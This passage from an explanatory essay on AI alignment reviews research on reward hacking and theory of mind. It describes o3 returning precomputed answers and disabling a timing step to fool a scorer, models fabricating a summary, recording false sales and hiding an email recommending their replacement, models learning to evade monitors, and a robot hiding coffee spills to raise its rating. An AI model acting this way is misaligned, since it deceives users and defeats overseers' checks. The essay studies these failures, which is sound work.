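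The two sides now agree on more than the tone of their exchanges suggests. MIRI's researchers concede that they didn't expect AI to handle language this well before it could match people at science, and that this has changed some of their views. The critics concede that they haven't shown how to make a system adopt a judge's ratings as its own aim, and they leave open how hard that will be. Part of the remaining disagreement is over what "human values" means. The critics mean what ordinary people say when asked, whereas some of MIRI's researchers mean what people would want if they knew much more and had thought much longer. A language model can predict what people would say fairly well, and that is probably enough for a task like getting someone a cup of coffee.

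They still disagree about whether good behaviour in today's models tells us much about more capable ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a middle position. It suggests that AI systems with motives unlike ours might be reliable enough in practice, even outside the conditions they were trained in, but calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this once they are smarter than people.

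Some critics also ask what "caring" would add if a language model already plans the handover the woman wants every time she asks. The best answer is that caring should make a difference when getting a high score conflicts with what the person wants, which researchers can test.

### Cheating with the answer in view

*Reward hacking*, or *specification gaming*, means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task didn't intend. The standard old example is a system whose boat circled targets instead of finishing its race. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, points out that the system had no idea what a race was, so it couldn't know that it was doing anything wrong. Language models can know when they are doing something wrong, and METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several that cheated on programming and research tasks,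 most often OpenAI's o3.

In one task, o3 had to write a program that ran as fast as possible and gave the right answer. It instead wrote a program that found and returned the answer the scoring system had already worked out. The program also disabled a step that the scorer needed for timing, so it appeared to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

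The ten answers all concern one plan, so they show that o3's verdict on that plan was stable, not that it would condemn all its cheating. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that what it had done *was* in line with the user's wishes. A model might also recognise the user's intention only when asked, much as the models in *SimpleToM* could identify what a character believed but didn't use it. o3's private reasoning gives some evidence of what it was working out beforehand. OpenAI ran METR's automatic detector on the reasoning from 2,752 earlier requests and shared the 15 most suspicious cases, in which o3 discussed how to get round the scoring. This shows that the cheating was planned, but o3 could have planned to exploit a scorer without considering that the user would object.

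How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set, where it could see the whole scoring program. Seeing the program makes cheating easier and may also suggest the idea. On most tasks, o3 apparently did what people wanted or failed without cheating, although METR thinks its methods missed some cheating.

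METR also tried adding different instructions to one of the tasks, running each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, and METR admits that the model could probably tell the scenario was contrived. METR knows of only one person who cheated in a similar way on its tasks, even though people could earn money for high scores. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

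### What makes it more common

OpenAI has since replaced o3, and METR didn't try to find out what causes the cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner looked for causes in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), using eight settings, most of which don't involve programming. In one, a model has to summarise articles but one of the files is empty, and the model can see that the scorer checks only the format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up a summary of the missing article. In another setting, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording a sale that doesn't count.

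Two of the settings come close to testing whether a model manages what people know. In one, a customer-service model has to send every customer a link for rating it, and the researchers measured how much more often it left out the link with angry customers than with friendly ones. In the other, an email assistant has to mark each message as one to read or ignore, and one message recommends replacing the assistant with a better one. The researchers compared how often the model hid this message with how often it hid the same advice about a different product. A hypothetical model that hid the first message 30% of the time and the second 10% would score 20%. The comparison separates self-serving choices from ordinary carelessness.

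Every leading model the researchers tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 gamed most often, and the two Claude models least often. To find out whether training was responsible, the researchers compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The second model gamed 32% to 170% more often than the first in every pair. (A rise from 10% of runs to 27% would be a 170% increase.) The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others.

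Part of the increase may reflect ability, since some earlier models got stuck in the harder settings before they had a chance to cheat. But the increase also fits step 2 of MIRI's argument, that a system's aims come from its training. Training that rewards a program for passing tests will reinforce whatever passes them, including tricks that no user would want. These rewarded habits can then work against the developers' written guidance about following people's intentions.

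### Did the models just misread the situation?

A more innocent explanation is that a model that sees a puzzle with a scoring program in plain view may take it for a game in which finding the loophole is part of the challenge. METR considers this possible, especially for security tasks that already call for breaking into things. In one of their settings, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tell the model that a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question will probably score highest. A model could reasonably infer that the person who mentions this wants the high score. In these cases the model has misjudged what somebody wants, which is a failure of theory of mind. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* also finds that the behaviour of models from Anthropic and OpenAI varies greatly with the wording of the prompt, as one would expect if they are trying to guess what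 kind of situation they are in.

A clear instruction hardly reduced cheating in METR's test, which suggests that misreading what people want isn't the only cause. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success letting a model give up on a task or telling it not to exploit a particular feature of its surroundings, but some gaming remained. The results may differ because METR only told o3 not to cheat, while the later instructions named the loophole. If so, an instruction works best when the engineer can already list what to forbid.

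All six models whose reasoning effort the researchers could vary gamed somewhat more at the high setting than at the low one, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. If the models had misread the situation, more time to reason should also have helped. The results also varied by task. With more reasoning, the Claude models recorded fewer false sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more.

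Misreading probably explains some of the cheating, and o3's own answers suggest on which tasks. It doesn't explain the plan that o3 disowned ten times. But the evidence doesn't show that the models had a secret goal. METR found that they described their tricks openly in their reasoning, and often in comments in the program itself, which would be odd if they were hiding an aim. The simplest explanation seems to be a habit from training, triggered by anything that looks like a scorer. A system with such a habit can know what people expect and still not act on it. MIRI's argument requires only that, though its predictions about much more capable systems require a good deal more.

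This openness may not last, because a developer who penalises a model whenever an automatic monitor catches it cheating also rewards any cheating the monitor misses. METR cites experiments in which strong pressure of this kind led models to evade the monitor. It suggests using the monitor to find the loophole and then fixing the scoring program. Similarly, a robot that loses points whenever a camera catches it tilting a cup could learn to tilt cups where the camera can't see, so the engineer would do better to find out why tilting raises its score.

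### Changing what people believe

A system can also use a good model of people to influence them. Suppose a robot's reward is the rating the woman gives it. When it carries the coffee fast, it spills some on the way from the kitchen one time in ten. She rates fast delivery 10 if she notices nothing wrong and 2 if she notices a spill, so the robot averages 9.2 if it leaves spills on the floor. When it carries the coffee slowly, it never spills and gets 9.5. It can get 10 by carrying the coffee fast and wiping up any spill before she comes past. To do this reliably, it has to know what she can see, what she will notice and what she will conclude, and the same skills would let it warn her about a refilled cup.

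Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether language models can produce beliefs through actions instead of arguments. They reversed the Sally and Anne story, so that the model has to arrange events to give Sally a particular belief instead of saying what she believes. It can send characters in and out of rooms, move objects and change their state. For example, to make Sally believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby, it could let her see the machine in the kitchen, send her out, and then move it to the lobby. Some tasks involved beliefs about beliefs, and some required up to three goals at once.

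Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people did 15 each. The models also got an ordinary version of every task, with a finished story and questions about it. A model passed this version only if it answered every question correctly. The table gives success rates for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, calculated from Slater and colleagues' reported counts.

| | Answered the questions | Produced the beliefs |
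|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0% |

Three of the models could usually say what a character would believe, but were much less often able to make the character believe it. GPT-5 did both about equally well and was the only model to outperform the human participants. It succeeded at 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had answered incorrectly, perhaps because it could choose a simple route to the goal, whereas the questions were about a story someone else had written. The gap between answering and acting, which looked like a basic weakness of language models, may therefore be partly a lack of planning skill that newer models are overcoming. This gap is different from o3's. GPT-5 was told to produce these beliefs,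 so its success shows that it can act on what it knows about people, but doesn't show what it would choose to do with that knowledge.

The people had to pass two simple versions of the task before taking part, but they had no special training. They dragged characters around a screen, while the models worked in text. People's performance also varied less than the models' between settings, such as a hotel and a wedding, which suggests a more general skill. The characters were far easier to manage than real people, because they went wherever the model sent them without considering why.

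Models and people were both better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for safety, since it suggests that honest influence is easier than deception. This is weak reassurance, because creating a false belief means hiding something as well as showing something, which is harder for anybody, and the difference was much smaller for GPT-5 than for weaker models. The experiment also gave the models no reason to deceive, so it didn't measure how often they would.

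Influence through conversation may work differently. Early experiments compared GPT-4 with human persuaders and tested whether it was more persuasive when it knew a person's age, gender or politics. A model can adapt an argument to someone's age without representing anything they believe, so greater persuasiveness wouldn't by itself show that it had a theory of mind. To learn how dangerous theory of mind is, researchers would have to vary what the model knows about the person's beliefs and see whether its persuasiveness changes.

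### Does a better model of people leave less to specify?

There is also a good case for giving machines more theory of mind. Most methods of training on human choices record which of two options a person preferred, but not why. If the woman turns down a cup that the robot is holding by the rim, she may object to fingers in her drink, or she may have seen that the robot was about to block her view. A system that infers she doesn't want the robot to touch anything that will go in her mouth can apply this to spoons, straws and bottles, while one that records only her choice needs more examples to cover them.

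Knowing her reasons also helps when her preferences change. A robot whose reward function was fitted to last month's choices will keep bringing her an open cup after she has started carrying her drink to the station. If the robot knows that she liked the open cup because the drink cooled faster, it can work out that she will now want a lid. The engineer could leave most of the 56 decisions about weights to such a system.

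Theory of mind could also protect people from manipulation. A household assistant that can tell when a caller is trying to deceive the woman could warn her or hang up. Detecting a deception may be easier than carrying one out, since a deceiver has to keep adapting to the victim. If so, better models of people would favour the defenders. Nobody seems to have tested this properly, and the advantage would help the woman only if the assistant acts in her interest.

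So a better model of the woman shortens the list of requirements but makes one item on it more important. If the engineer rewards the robot for her satisfaction, a robot that understands her can raise it by meeting her expectations, lowering them, or hiding its failures. He can partly prevent the last two by scoring outcomes that her beliefs can't affect. If the robot weighs the cup in the kitchen and again at her desk, a loss of 20 grams means it spilled some coffee, even if the floor is clean. But a scale can't measure whether she felt crowded when the arm came near. He has to ask her, and the robot may have learned what makes her say she is happy.
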